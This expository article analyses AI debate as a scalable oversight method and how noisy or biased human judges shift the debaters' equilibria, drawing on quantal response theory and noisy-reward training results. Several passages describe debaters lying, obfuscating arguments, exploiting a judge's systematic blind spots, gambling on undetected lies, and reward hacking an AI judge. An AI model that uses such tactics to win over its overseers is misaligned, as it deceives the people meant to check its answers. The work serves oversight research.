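# How Boundedly Rational Human Judges Change the Equilibria of AI Debate

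## The debate game and the judge it assumes

AI debate is a proposed method for training and supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems, the debaters, answer the same question and argue about it before a judge, who picks a winner. The judge is a person or a model standing in for one. The reward is zero-sum, and over many debates training pushes both systems towards whatever wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*, hoping that the truth would win.

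Debate belongs to scalable oversight, a field that looks for ways to supervise systems whose work is too complex for their supervisors to grade directly. A reader who would never find the mistake in a thousand-page proof may still recognise it when someone points to the line. Methods related to debate already have practical uses. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that developers have trained mathematical reasoning models at large scale by having one model criticise a proof and another criticise the criticism.

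Human judges get tired, skim, start out with opinions and lose track of long arguments. Economists call decision-making under such limits bounded rationality. If such a judge rewards the wrong debater often enough, or predictably enough, training could teach the debaters to argue for false answers. How much error that takes, and of what kind, is a question about the equilibria of the debate game.

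### How a debate runs

Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Neither debater has an assigned side, so both may give the same answer, whereas in a courtroom or school debate someone has to defend the weaker case. After training, users can take a system's answer without running the debate.

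Irving and colleagues illustrate the rules with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither side can add anything that would change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line of objections instead of listing every argument for and against every destination. A debater who abandons that line loses. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii, she would have conceded that Bali beats Alaska. The judge therefore sees only one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. That path is evidence about the rest of the tree only because each debater had an incentive to attack the weakest point in the other's case.

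### A game with two answers

Debate is a zero-sum game, meaning that one debater's gain always equals the other's loss. The debaters' chances of winning add up to one rather than zero, but subtracting one half from each debater's reward makes the sum zero without changing either debater's choices.

Take an invented question with one true answer and one tempting false one. Each debater picks an answer without seeing the other's pick. If they pick the same answer, a coin toss decides the winner. If they differ, the judge sides with the true answer with probability p, the verdict probability, and suppose that p is 0.8. The first debater's chances of winning are then:

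| | Second debater picks true | Second debater picks false |
|---|---|---|
| First debater picks true | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| First debater picks false | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A best response is the choice that does best against a given choice by the opponent. The first debater's best response is always the true answer, which earns 0.5 rather than 0.2 against a true answer and 0.8 rather than 0.5 against a false one. The game is symmetric, so the same is true for the second debater. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, and the only one in this game is for both debaters to tell the truth. The value of the game, which is the reward the first player can expect when both play optimally, is 0.5.

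If p falls to 0.4, the 0.8 in the table becomes 0.4 and the 0.2 becomes 0.6. The false answer is then the best response to everything, so both debaters give it. The value is still 0.5, so an even split of wins between two well-trained debaters is not evidence that their answers are true or false. When p is above one half, the game has a truth-favouring equilibrium, in which neither debater can gain by changing strategy and the winning answer is the true one. Honest play, meaning choosing the true answer and defending it with true claims, needs only a judge who is right more often than not on the question at hand.

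### Why lying should be harder

The table takes p as given. Irving and colleagues suggested that p should be high because a lie is harder to defend than to refute, an empirical claim that they thought might hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, they also hoped that both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they could in every Nash equilibrium, that ordinary self-play training would get close to such an equilibrium, and that the resulting systems would be about as capable as ones trained without any safety measures.

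One of their examples shows the mechanism. The question is how many prime numbers lie below some huge number x, and no judge can count them. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the halves must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob again points to the false part, and after enough halvings they disagree about a single number. The judge checks whether that number is prime. Until then, the judge only has to add and subtract. Because Bob can trace any false total to a single number that the judge can check, Alice's best opening move is to state the true count.

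A theorem generalises the example by treating the judge as any algorithm that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time. Such a judge can verify a single system's answers to problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found. If it instead judges a debate with enough turns between optimal debaters, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, which is believed to be a far larger class and contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and do not expect practical systems to reach that far.

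The strongest objection to the claim about lying concerns the debaters and would hold even with a perfect judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest debater can split an easy question into subquestions so hard that the opponent cannot locate the flaw, even when both debaters know there is one. Such obfuscated arguments had already appeared in earlier experiments, and much of the later theory of debate consists of new rules to prevent them.

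The 2018 paper raises doubts about the judge. One concern is belief bias, the human tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion sounds right. Another is that no real system plays optimally, so what matters is behaviour near an equilibrium, which "depends critically on the human judge" and on the judge's instructions. A judge who mostly rewards the better argument will shape debaters differently from one who mostly rewards exposing flaws. The paper's closing list of open problems says that the theorem's judges are limited in power but never make mistakes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes this assumption of human infallibility as a common criticism of debate.

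### When a debate promotes truth

Kovařík and Carey (2019) turned the proposal into a formal game in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* Chance first picks a state of the world, which only the debaters see. In the answering phase, the debaters choose their answers simultaneously. In the arguing phase, they take turns making arguments. The judge may then run one check on the world, such as comparing the menus of two restaurants, and assigns rewards that sum to zero. The outcome is the answer of the debater with the higher reward, and the debate error is the distance between that outcome and the true answer. For a question with a clear right answer, the error is zero or one.

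The two phases make the game easier to solve, because one can work backwards. For any pair of answers, the arguing phase is a zero-sum game with its own value. These values form a table, and in the answering phase one debater chooses the row and the other chooses the column. In the two-answer example, the figure 0.8 in the table stands for a whole argument and the verdict on it.

Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if, in every possible world and every Nash equilibrium, every outcome that can occur has a debate error of zero. If the error never exceeds some small number ε, the debate is ε-truth promoting. A weaker version requires only that the error be small on average. By the strict definition, the two-answer game with p at 0.8 promotes truth, even though its judge would be wrong one time in five when the answers differed, because in equilibrium they never differ. Debaters still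 in training do give different answers, and a fifth of the rewards then go to the wrong one. This is one reason to study behaviour near the equilibrium as well as at it.

A judge who reasons perfectly does not guarantee a true outcome either. In a simplified version that Kovařík and Carey call feature debate, the world is a long list of features, and each argument truthfully reveals one of them. The judge updates correctly on each argument but hears only N from each side. If the answer depends on N features or fewer, the debate promotes truth, because either debater can reveal everything relevant alone. If it depends on N + 1, the judge's error can be as large as possible. Suppose the question is whether all N + 1 parts of a machine work, and they all do. The debater who says "no" reveals only irrelevant features, and the other can show only that N parts work, so the judge never sees the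 complete case. Kovařík and Carey also use this model to construct questions that reward stalling and confusing the judge.

In a footnote, Kovařík and Carey define the judge as a parameter of the game, not a player. This parameter fixes the legal answers and arguments, when the debate stops, the check on the world and the rewards. The debaters respond to the judge, who does not respond to them. Kovařík and Carey left to future work the question of how gracefully debate fails as judges depart further from the ideal. They suggested modelling a biased judge as one who starts with wrong beliefs about how likely each state of the world is.

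### Noise and bias

A judge can depart from the ideal in two ways that look identical in an accuracy score. Compare two invented judges:

- Judge A errs at random: on any question, each verdict has a one-in-five chance of being wrong.
- Judge B errs systematically: on four questions out of five every verdict is right, and on the fifth every verdict is wrong.

Two judges can both be right 80% of the time but make different kinds of error. Judge A's errors are random (noise) and vary from one verdict to the next, so the majority of nine independent verdicts on the same question is right about 98% of the time. Judge B's errors are systematic (bias) and recur on the same questions, so nine verdicts are no more accurate than one. The kind of error also changes how the debaters should play, because it determines p, the probability that the judge picks the true answer on a given question. With Judge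 A, p is 0.8 on every question, so honest play is always the best response. With Judge B, p is 1 on most questions and 0 on the rest, and when p is 0, both debaters do best by giving the false answer.

Irving and colleagues' only experiment offers limited evidence that debaters can find a judge's bias. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few visible pixels. Two debaters, one honest and one lying, took turns revealing pixels to it. With six random pixels, the network was right 59.4% of the time. With six pixels that the debaters chose, it sided with the honest one 88.9% of the time when the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance. Its mistakes on random pixels were spread fairly widely across the digits, but the lies that succeeded in debate were concentrated on 8 and 9. Liars could pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 particularly easily.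 The experimenters attributed this to a rule that let debaters reveal only inked pixels, which kept the honest debater from showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. Debate sharply reduced the total number of errors, and those that remained reflected a predictable weakness in the judge.

People have such weak spots too. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, lists some of the sources in the *Cognitive Science* part of its research agenda, including limited attention, idiosyncratic prior beliefs, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. One remedy it lists is pooling several people's ratings. Irving and colleagues had likewise suggested a majority vote of randomly chosen judges as a remedy for belief bias. Pooling can reduce bias when people have different blind spots, but it doesn't correct the ones they share. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*,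 a post from the Institute, states that protocols that consult people can deal with noise by asking often enough, but can avoid systematic errors only by asking different questions.

### Three places for the judge

Theorists have modelled the judge as a fixed rule, a player or an oracle, and a judging error means something different in each model.

In Kovařík and Carey's framework, the judge is a fixed rule that turns a debate transcript into a verdict. The rule can be changed to include errors, for example by making the verdict partly random, but the equilibrium still involves only the two debaters' strategies. Lechner and colleagues object that most such analyses assume the debaters know the rule, when in training they have to learn it from verdicts. In their own model, they construct problems that a learner can master with d mistakes when all the feedback is right, but on which k wrong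 verdicts force it to make a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to d times k.

A judge who is a player has goals and makes choices based on what the debaters are likely to do. This changes the equilibria even if the judge makes no errors. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proves that a judge who plays optimally against two opposed debaters does no better than one who ignores the transcript. That baseline is a "babbling equilibrium", in which messages carry no information because their senders aim to persuade. The proof assumes a limit on how strongly the evidence can favour one answer. The debate about primes has no such limit, because its last step settles which answer is correct.

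Other work models the player as boundedly rational. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study a user who consults several AI systems with differing aims and then acts by quantal response, choosing better options more often but not always. In every equilibrium, the user does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned system, provided that a weighted mix of the systems' aims comes close to the user's own and that an aligned system could have taught the user roughly what each action is worth. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, instead studies a human who doesn't account for how debaters select their evidence. If there are two possible answers, the truth is slightly easier to support, and the debaters slightly prefer the human to be wrong, then under some further technical conditions an even number of debaters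 will all tell the truth and an odd number will all lie.

When the judge is modelled as an oracle, the protocol's rules break the question down and the human answers only the small questions at the end, as the judge of the prime-counting debate did. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) allows the oracle's answers to vary at random, and makes the result more reliable by repeating the protocol and taking the majority outcome. Li and colleagues write that all earlier theory of debate treats human judgment as a black box of this kind, though that describes the work based on computational complexity better than it describes Kovařík and Carey's. Li and colleagues also prove that, for the class of problems it covers, their own protocol is about as efficient as any that uses human judgment as a black box. They argue that theorists will have to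 make assumptions about how people judge to go further.

UK AISI raised a related question in *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory*, published in August 2025 as part of the Alignment Project, a research fund of over £15 million. In the section on bounded rationality, UK AISI notes that much alignment work represents limited rationality as limited computing power, and asks whether other formalisations would give the debate game different equilibria. The question is mainly about how powerful AI systems will behave, but UK AISI also recommends studying cases in which both sides are bounded, the human much more so than the AI, and suggests behavioural economics as a source of models.

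## The quantal response model and how it fits human choices

So far we have assumed the verdict probability p. A model of noisy judging should explain why the same judge might be almost certain to pick the true answer in one debate and close to guessing in another. The quantal response model does this with one extra parameter. People who follow it usually choose the better option, and they make fewer mistakes as the gap between the options widens. Judge A does not follow it, because A gets one verdict in five wrong however one-sided the debate is.

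### From random shocks to the logit rule

The idea behind the quantal response model comes from experiments on perception. People asked which of two lights is brighter are nearly always right when the difference is large, and come close to guessing as it shrinks. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) describes the standard explanation, which is that the viewer perceives each light's true brightness plus a random shock and picks the light with the larger total.

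The same reasoning applies to a debate judge. Let the perceived lead, Δ, be how much stronger the judge finds the true side's case than the false side's. Each time, random shocks, such as lapses of attention, shift the judge's impression of the true side's case by ε_T and of the false side's by ε_F. The judge picks the true answer if Δ + ε_T > ε_F, so p is the probability that ε_F − ε_T < Δ.

To get a formula, one has to assume a distribution for the shocks. The usual choice is the extreme value distribution, in which a shock falls below a number x with probability exp(−e^(−λx)), independently for each side. If the true side's shock happens to be x, the false side's shock is small enough with probability exp(−e^(−λ(x + Δ))). Averaging that over all possible values of x gives the logit rule:

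p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λΔ))

The parameter λ is the judge's precision. At zero the verdict is a coin flip, and as λ approaches infinity random error disappears. For choices outside debate, Δ is simply the difference in value between the better option and the worse one. The rule gives these chances of choosing the better option:

| Precision (λ) | Difference of 0 | Difference of 0.5 | Difference of 1 | Difference of 2 |
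|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |

The value 0.73 appears three times because the choice probability depends only on the product of λ and the payoff difference. This means λ has units, so a λ of 1 with payoffs in dollars describes the same behavior as a λ of 0.01 with payoffs in cents.

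The shocks can represent lapses or stable differences between people. If they represent stable differences, the curve describes a pool of judges who each give the same verdict every time but disagree with one another.

### Equilibrium among players who make mistakes

The brightness of a light is fixed, but the value of an option in a game depends on what the other players do, and they make mistakes too. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, defined a quantal response equilibrium as a fixed point where each player's choice probabilities are quantal responses to the values that everyone's choice probabilities create. As the errors shrink to zero, the logit version approaches a Nash equilibrium.

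In a version of matching pennies that the economist Jack Ochs ran in the laboratory, the row player chooses up or down, and the column player chooses left or right. Row earns 4 points for up and left, 1 for down and right, and nothing otherwise. Column earns 1 point in the two cases where row earns nothing. In the Nash equilibrium, column plays left 20% of the time, which makes row's two options equally good, and row plays up half the time, which makes column's two options equally good. Raising row's prize for up and left from 4 points to 9 would not change how often row plays up in equilibrium, because that depends only on column's payoffs. But real players in row's position play up more often when the prize is larger.

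Quantal response equilibrium predicts such a response. Suppose λ is 1.85, with payoffs in 1982 US cents, the unit McKelvey and Palfrey used. In equilibrium, row plays up 61.6% of the time and column plays left 38.3% of the time. Each player's probabilities are the logit response to the other's. Against that column player, row earns an average of 0.427 cents from up and 0.172 cents from down. Multiplying the difference by 1.85 and applying the logit rule gives 61.6%. The same calculation for column gives 38.3%.

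McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, extended quantal response equilibrium to sequential games. Their agent quantal response equilibrium treats each decision as made by a separate agent, who draws new payoff shocks and expects later agents to err too. They applied it to signalling games, in which an informed player sends a message and an uninformed one reacts to it, much as a judge reacts to debaters. It predicted patterns in two sets of signalling experiments, including some that conflicted with the standard refinements of Nash equilibrium.

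### Estimating precision

Researchers estimate λ by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the observed choices most probable. If a person chooses between two options, one worth a dollar more than the other, and takes the better one 73 times in 100, the best estimate is the λ at which the rule gives that option a probability of 0.73, or about 1 per dollar. In a game, a computer finds the equilibrium for each candidate λ, adds up the log probabilities that equilibrium assigns to the observed choices, and keeps the λ with the highest total.

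Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, repeated McKelvey and Palfrey's original estimates for the Ochs game and obtained the same λ for the early rounds. Dividing the rounds into blocks shows what happened as players gained experience:

| Rounds | Up, observed | Up, fitted | Left, observed | Left, fitted | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 61.6% | 36.6% | 38.3% | 1.85 |
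| 17–32 | 57.3% | 61.0% | 39.3% | 40.5% | 1.57 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 61.4% | 30.2% | 30.1% | 3.31 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 50.0% | 28.5% | 20.0% | effectively infinite |

Precision seems to rise with practice, though not steadily, and the estimate in the last row is suspect. In those four rounds, both row and column players chose the option that paid less at the observed frequencies more than half the time. The estimated precision was infinite because the Nash equilibrium was the closest point the model could reach. When Turocy used a quicker method, which calculates each option's value directly from the observed frequencies, the estimate for the same rounds was zero.

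The centipede game gave another early test. Two players take turns, and each can either take the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or pass. Backward reasoning implies that the first player should take at once, but people rarely do. Passing early can be worthwhile if the opponent might pass by mistake, so quantal response can explain behaviour that economists had attributed to altruism. However, the fitted model overestimates how often people take on the first move. According to the corrected tables in McKelvey and Palfrey's 2015 erratum to their paper on sequential games, 7% of first movers took immediately in the four-move version, while the model gave 25%. In the six-move version, fewer than 1% did, while the model gave 24%. The estimated λ was 1.70 for four moves and 0.61 for six, and adding a second parameter to the model roughly doubled both estimates.

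Small samples also make λ hard to estimate precisely. Turocy ran 100 simulations of the Ochs game, each with 50 rounds and a true λ of 1.5, and estimated λ from each one. The average estimate was almost exactly right, but individual estimates ran from 0 to 5.2, and half were below 1.05 or above 1.88.

### Can the model fit anything?

After early fits impressed economists, *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) showed that a good fit in a single game is uninformative unless the researcher restricts the payoff shocks beforehand. For any finite game in which players move once and simultaneously, and any pattern of behaviour in which each option has some chance of being played, some set of shocks that average zero makes the pattern a quantal response equilibrium. This holds even if the shocks must be independent, provided their distributions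 may differ, or must have identical distributions, provided they may be correlated.

In an example from Goeree, Holt and Palfrey's 2005 paper, one person chooses between two options, worth 1 and 2. The person always values the better option correctly, but overrates the worse one by 2 nine times in ten, making it look worth 3, and underrates it by 18 one time in ten. These errors average zero, yet the person picks the worse option 90% of the time. A debate judge with errors like these would rate both sides correctly on average and still side with the false answer in nine debates out of ten.

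Goeree and colleagues replied to Haile's result, then still a draft, by putting conditions on the choice probabilities. A quantal response is "regular" if every option has some chance of being chosen, the probabilities change smoothly with the options' values, an option becomes more likely when its own value rises, and a better option is always more likely than a worse one. The last condition, monotonicity, excludes the rigged example. In a game related to the Ochs game, the conditions also rule out five-sixths of all possible combinations of the two players' choice frequencies as equilibria, whatever the exact shape of the response curve.

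Haile and colleagues accept that these conditions make the model testable, and they never claimed to have refuted it. The two sides still disagree about how natural the restrictions are. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) defends the model and calls the objection irrelevant in practice, because virtually every application assumes that shocks are independent and identically distributed. Under that assumption, a person choosing between two equally good options picks each with probability one half. Haile and colleagues doubt that such shocks are always realistic. For instance, one might expect larger payoffs to come with larger errors, and similar options to have similar errors.

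Jacob Goeree, who co-wrote the reply, has since become a critic of the model. *S Equilibrium* (Goeree and García-Pola, 2023) reports a game with three options in which 88% of players chose the same one. No regular quantal response equilibrium can produce that result, because if most players chose that option, another would have a slightly higher payoff, and players who correctly anticipated this would have to choose the other one more often. Statistical tests rejected the model's predictions about choices in most of the paper's games and about beliefs in all of them. Goeree and García-Pola also object that researchers often pick the response function after seeing the data, which makes the fit look more precise than it is.

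The three-option failure comes from the assumption that players correctly predict one another's choices. A judge who only compares two cases makes no such predictions. One can therefore use the logit rule for the verdict without accepting quantal response equilibrium as a theory of how people play games.

### Where noise ends and bias begins

If value means the real merit of each case, monotonicity makes the difference between a noisy judge and a biased one precise. Let s be how much stronger the true side's case really is, and let p, the probability that the judge picks the true side, rise smoothly with s. If the judge is equally likely to pick either side when the cases are equally good, then p is above one half whenever s is positive, and the judge's errors are noise, however imprecise the judge is. If the true side instead has only a 40% chance when the cases are equally good, then p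 stays below one half when its case is slightly better, and the judge is biased in those debates.

With only two answers, the only test is whether the curve's height is one half at equal merit. Shocks that average zero don't guarantee this, as the rigged example shows. The difference between the two shocks has to be as likely to favour one side as the other.

Whether people's choices satisfy monotonicity can depend on how value is measured. In *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002), each player chose between a safe option that paid 160 or 200 cents and a risky one that paid 10 or 370. If players care only about expected money, column players choose the risky option at least half the time in every quantal response equilibrium. They actually chose it 35% of the time. Given how often the row players chose each of their options, the risky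 option was worth about 201 cents on average and the safe one about 181, so the column players usually chose the option with the lower expected payoff. Adding noise to the model could not explain this, but the model fitted their choices well once it allowed for risk aversion by measuring payoffs by how much players valued the money rather than by the amount.

A debate judge can likewise respond consistently to how convincing a case feels but inconsistently to whether it is true. Suppose a bias of size b favours the false side, so that the perceived lead is Δ = s − b. If s is 1 and b is 1.5, then Δ is −0.5. A judge with a precision of 1 picks the true answer 38% of the time, and one with a precision of 5 picks it only 8% of the time. Both judges follow the logit rule, but the more precise one is wrong more often. Fitting the rule to a judge's choices therefore cannot rule out bias unless someone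 has measured the merits of the cases independently.

### Borrowing an estimate for a debate judge

Estimates of λ from the game experiments vary too much to insert one into a model of debate. In the same units as the Ochs figures, McKelvey and Palfrey's other estimates were about 1.3 for a game with four options per player and 0.25 for one with five. Goeree and colleagues compared three sets of matching pennies experiments and found nearly identical levels of risk aversion (0.42, 0.44 and 0.43), but the error parameter, which is 1/λ, was 0.010, 0.150 and 0.042, a fifteenfold range. They suspected that differences in payoff scales, participants and procedures explained the variation. As Haile and colleagues observe, researchers typically estimate a new λ for every version of an experiment, so a good fit in each version is not evidence that one value fits them all.

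Difficulty accounts for some of the variation. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) collected more than 90,000 choices in 2,416 two-option games for *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*. They scored models on a scale from 0% for random guessing to 100% for a neural network trained on the data. Nash equilibrium scored 24%. A model with quantal response, risk aversion and one step of strategic reasoning scored 82% when its parameters were the same in every game. A version with two steps of reasoning and noise that varied from game to game scored 96%. People chose more noisily in games that were harder to work out, such as those with awkward trade-offs between the options. They also took longer over these games and felt less sure of their answers. A judge's λ probably also falls as debates become longer or more technical, and those are the debates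 the method is meant for.

Under the logit rule, choices become more accurate as the stakes rise. With a precision of 1 per dollar, someone choosing between $2 and $1 picks the larger amount 73% of the time, and someone choosing between $200 and $100 almost always does. But when Susan Laury and Charles Holt raised payoffs from several dollars to several hundred, people's choices did not become less variable. Goeree and colleagues suggest a power rule for such cases, in which the probability of each choice depends on the ratio of the values rather than their difference. In the rule's simplest form, people pick the larger amount two-thirds of the time in both examples. If judges resemble Laury and Holt's participants, paying them a hundred times more will not make their verdicts a hundred times more precise.

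Debate is also harder to model because nobody knows Δ. The experimenter sets the payoffs in a laboratory game, but nobody assigns a known value to the strength of an argument. A judge who is right 80% of the time has a λΔ of about 1.39, which could describe a precise judge of close debates or an imprecise judge of lopsided ones. A single accuracy figure also cannot test the rule, because any accuracy above 50% corresponds to some positive λΔ. Testing it would require debates whose leads differ by known amounts.

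One natural unit for the lead is log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the judge's probability for the true answer to their probability for the false one. If a judge thinks the true answer is 75% likely, the lead is the logarithm of 3, or 1.10. The judge then picks the true answer 75% of the time at a precision of 1, and 90% of the time at a precision of 2. Feng, Ho and Tang (2023), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, use expected payoffs instead, in a model where one persuader discloses evidence to a receiver who follows the logit rule. If a correct verdict is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the same 75% belief gives a lead of 0.5. At that belief, a precision of 2.2 on the payoff scale is equivalent to a precision of 1 on the log-odds scale.

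A persuader may not need to know λ. Feng and colleagues proved that if the persuader wants the same decision whatever the truth is, a plan designed for a perfectly rational receiver can secure at least half of what a persuader who knew λ could achieve. If the persuader's reward also depends on the truth, no plan made without knowing λ guarantees any fixed share. A debater who has committed to an answer resembles the first kind of persuader, but the persuader in the proof faces no opponent and fixes a disclosure policy in advance.

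## How random error in the verdict changes the debaters' best play

A debater facing a judge who follows the logit rule may not need to know the judge's precision, λ, either. Suppose that the transcript alone determines the perceived lead Δ, that λ stays the same whatever the debaters say, and that each debater can predict the other's replies. A larger Δ then gives the true side a better chance of winning at every finite λ above zero. The debater with the true answer therefore tries to make Δ as large as possible, and its opponent tries to make it as small as possible. The best arguments for doing so don't depend on λ, so both debaters should argue the same way whether the judge is careless or careful.

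Kovařík and Carey work out the debaters' best play for questions where each piece of evidence is independent of the others. On the log-odds scale, each piece shifts the judge's belief by a fixed amount and the shifts add up, so each debater presents the strongest pieces for its own side until its turns run out. If a judge adds up the evidence correctly and then makes a random error in the verdict, the strongest pieces are still the best to present.

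Noise reduces how much a better argument improves a debater's chance of winning. An argument that takes a debater from a level position to a lead of 1 raises its chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.88 if λ is 2, but only to 0.62 if λ is 0.5 and to 0.52 if λ is 0.1. When λ is low, a debater in training therefore needs many more debates to discover that the argument helps.

A little noise can be useful, however. A judge with no random error always picks the leading debater, so a debater who leads by 0.1 gains nothing by improving its case. If the judge has a precision of 1, extending that lead to 1 raises the debater's chance of winning from 52% to 73%. Irving and colleagues point out a similar benefit when speaking order gives one debater a small advantage. If having the last word is worth a lead of 0.2 and the cases are otherwise equal, a judge with no random error always picks the last speaker,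 while a judge with a precision of 1 does so 55% of the time.

### Choosing an answer

In the two-answer game, the debaters also choose what to defend. Suppose that the opponent picks the true answer with probability q. A debater can then expect to earn:

- q × ½ + (1 − q) × p from the true answer
- q × (1 − p) + (1 − q) × ½ from the false answer

The difference is p − ½, because q cancels out. Truth is therefore the best choice whenever the judge is right more than half the time, whatever the opponent does. The gain from telling the truth is 0.01 if the judge is right 51% of the time and 0.49 if the judge is right 99% of the time.

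The size of the gain matters if the debaters make mistakes too. Suppose they choose answers by quantal response, picking the true one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−m(p − ½))), where m is the debaters' own precision. If m is 20, the results are:

| Judge's p | Chance that a debater picks the true answer | Chance that the winning answer is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
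| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

With p at 0.55, a quarter of the winning answers are false even though the true answer is the better choice in every debate. More precise debaters can make up for the weak incentive. If their precision m were 100, they would pick the true answer 99% of the time with the same judge.

A true answer may also take more work to find or more words to defend. If this extra effort lowers a debater's payoff by c, measured in the same units as the chance of winning, honest play is the better choice only when p − ½ is greater than c. With p at 0.55 and c at 0.1, the true answer is worse by 0.05, and debaters with an m of 20 pick it only 27% of the time. They behave as if the judge favoured falsehood, even though the judge's errors are random.

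### Learning from noisy rewards

AI systems trained on deliberately corrupted rewards show a similar threshold. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe a grader by a number J, the chance that it rewards a correct answer minus the chance that it rewards an incorrect one. In the two-answer game, J is p − ½. Rad and colleagues trained a small language model to write Python programs and randomly flipped the test results that served as its reward. The model solved about 12.8% of problems at the first attempt before training. Afterwards it solved:

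| J | Equivalent p in the two-answer game | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | none | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 14.6% to 16.0% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2% |

The first two rows have no equivalent in debate because a true answer earns only one half against another true answer, so even a perfect debate judge gives a J of only 0.5. At a J of 0.3, the model did better when the grader's only mistakes were rejecting correct programs than when they were accepting wrong ones. The collapse in the last row may be partly an artefact of the training software, which gave no reward to responses over the length limit.

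According to the theory in the same paper, noise slows learning but doesn't change the final result, provided that J is positive. Halving J roughly doubles the number of training steps needed. The runs were too short to confirm that noisy and clean training reach the same result. The theory makes an exception when developers penalise a model for drifting too far from its starting point, as they often do. Training then settles on a mixture of right and wrong answers, with more wrong ones when J is small. Debaters with a limited m end up in a similar position.

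Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, instead reversed all the grades for a programming problem at once, with a fixed probability. Reversing them 20% of the time shrinks the average learning signal to 60% of its full size, as a debate judge with a p of 0.8 does. In their main experiment, reversal rates up to 20% lowered the model's performance by less than one percentage point, and a rate of 30% lowered it by about two. The drop was large at 40%. The smaller drops are uncertain by a few points.

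Errors in debate verdicts occur separately in each debate, so they more closely resemble another of Plesner and colleagues' conditions, in which errors affected each program separately. At an error rate of 10%, these errors lowered the model's best score by about three or four points more than errors that affected the whole group did, though the comparison rests on only a few runs.

The errors in both experiments were random, so the model could not cause them. Real judges are easier to exploit. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a single model trained on an AI judge's verdicts earned higher and higher rewards while its accuracy peaked and then fell.

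### Gambling from behind

Debaters cannot always predict how an argument will land, and a debater who is losing may prefer an unpredictable one. Suppose a debater trails by 2 and can make a risky argument that will either leave it trailing by 4 or draw it level, with equal odds. The average lead stays the same, but the chance of winning rises:

| Judge's precision (λ) | Chance without the gamble | Chance with the gamble |
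|---|---|---|
| 5 | under 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

A debater who is far behind has reason to gamble, because they have little to lose by falling further behind and much to gain by catching up. The leader has reason to avoid gambling. At a precision of 1, the same gamble would cut the leader's chance of winning from 0.88 to 0.74. Noise makes gambling less attractive to the trailing debater, because the chance of winning then rises almost in proportion to the lead.

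Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, in which a player who is behind may start a large fight that makes the expected score worse but a win more likely. In debate, the gamble could be an honest search for a subtle argument that might prove important, or it could be a lie. Suppose a lie goes unnoticed 80% of the time, leaving the liar ahead by 1, and is exposed 20% of the time, leaving the liar behind by 14. On average the liar trails by 2, but at a precision of 1 the liar wins 58% of the time. That puts p at 0.42, so the false answer is the better choice. A judge with no random error would reward the same lie 80% of the time.

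The problem comes from rewarding only wins. Irving and colleagues suggest a graded score between −1 and 1, with the opponent receiving the negative of that score. If the score reflected the size of a debater's lead, the bold lie would earn a negative score on average. But judges would have to give more than a simple verdict and use the scale consistently.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a related problem from debates between people on physics questions. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whichever estimate turns out closer, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano's remedy is to score each debater by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The dishonest debater then scores 0.02 higher than the honest one when the claim is true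 and 5.3 lower when it is false, which averages to about 0.09 lower.

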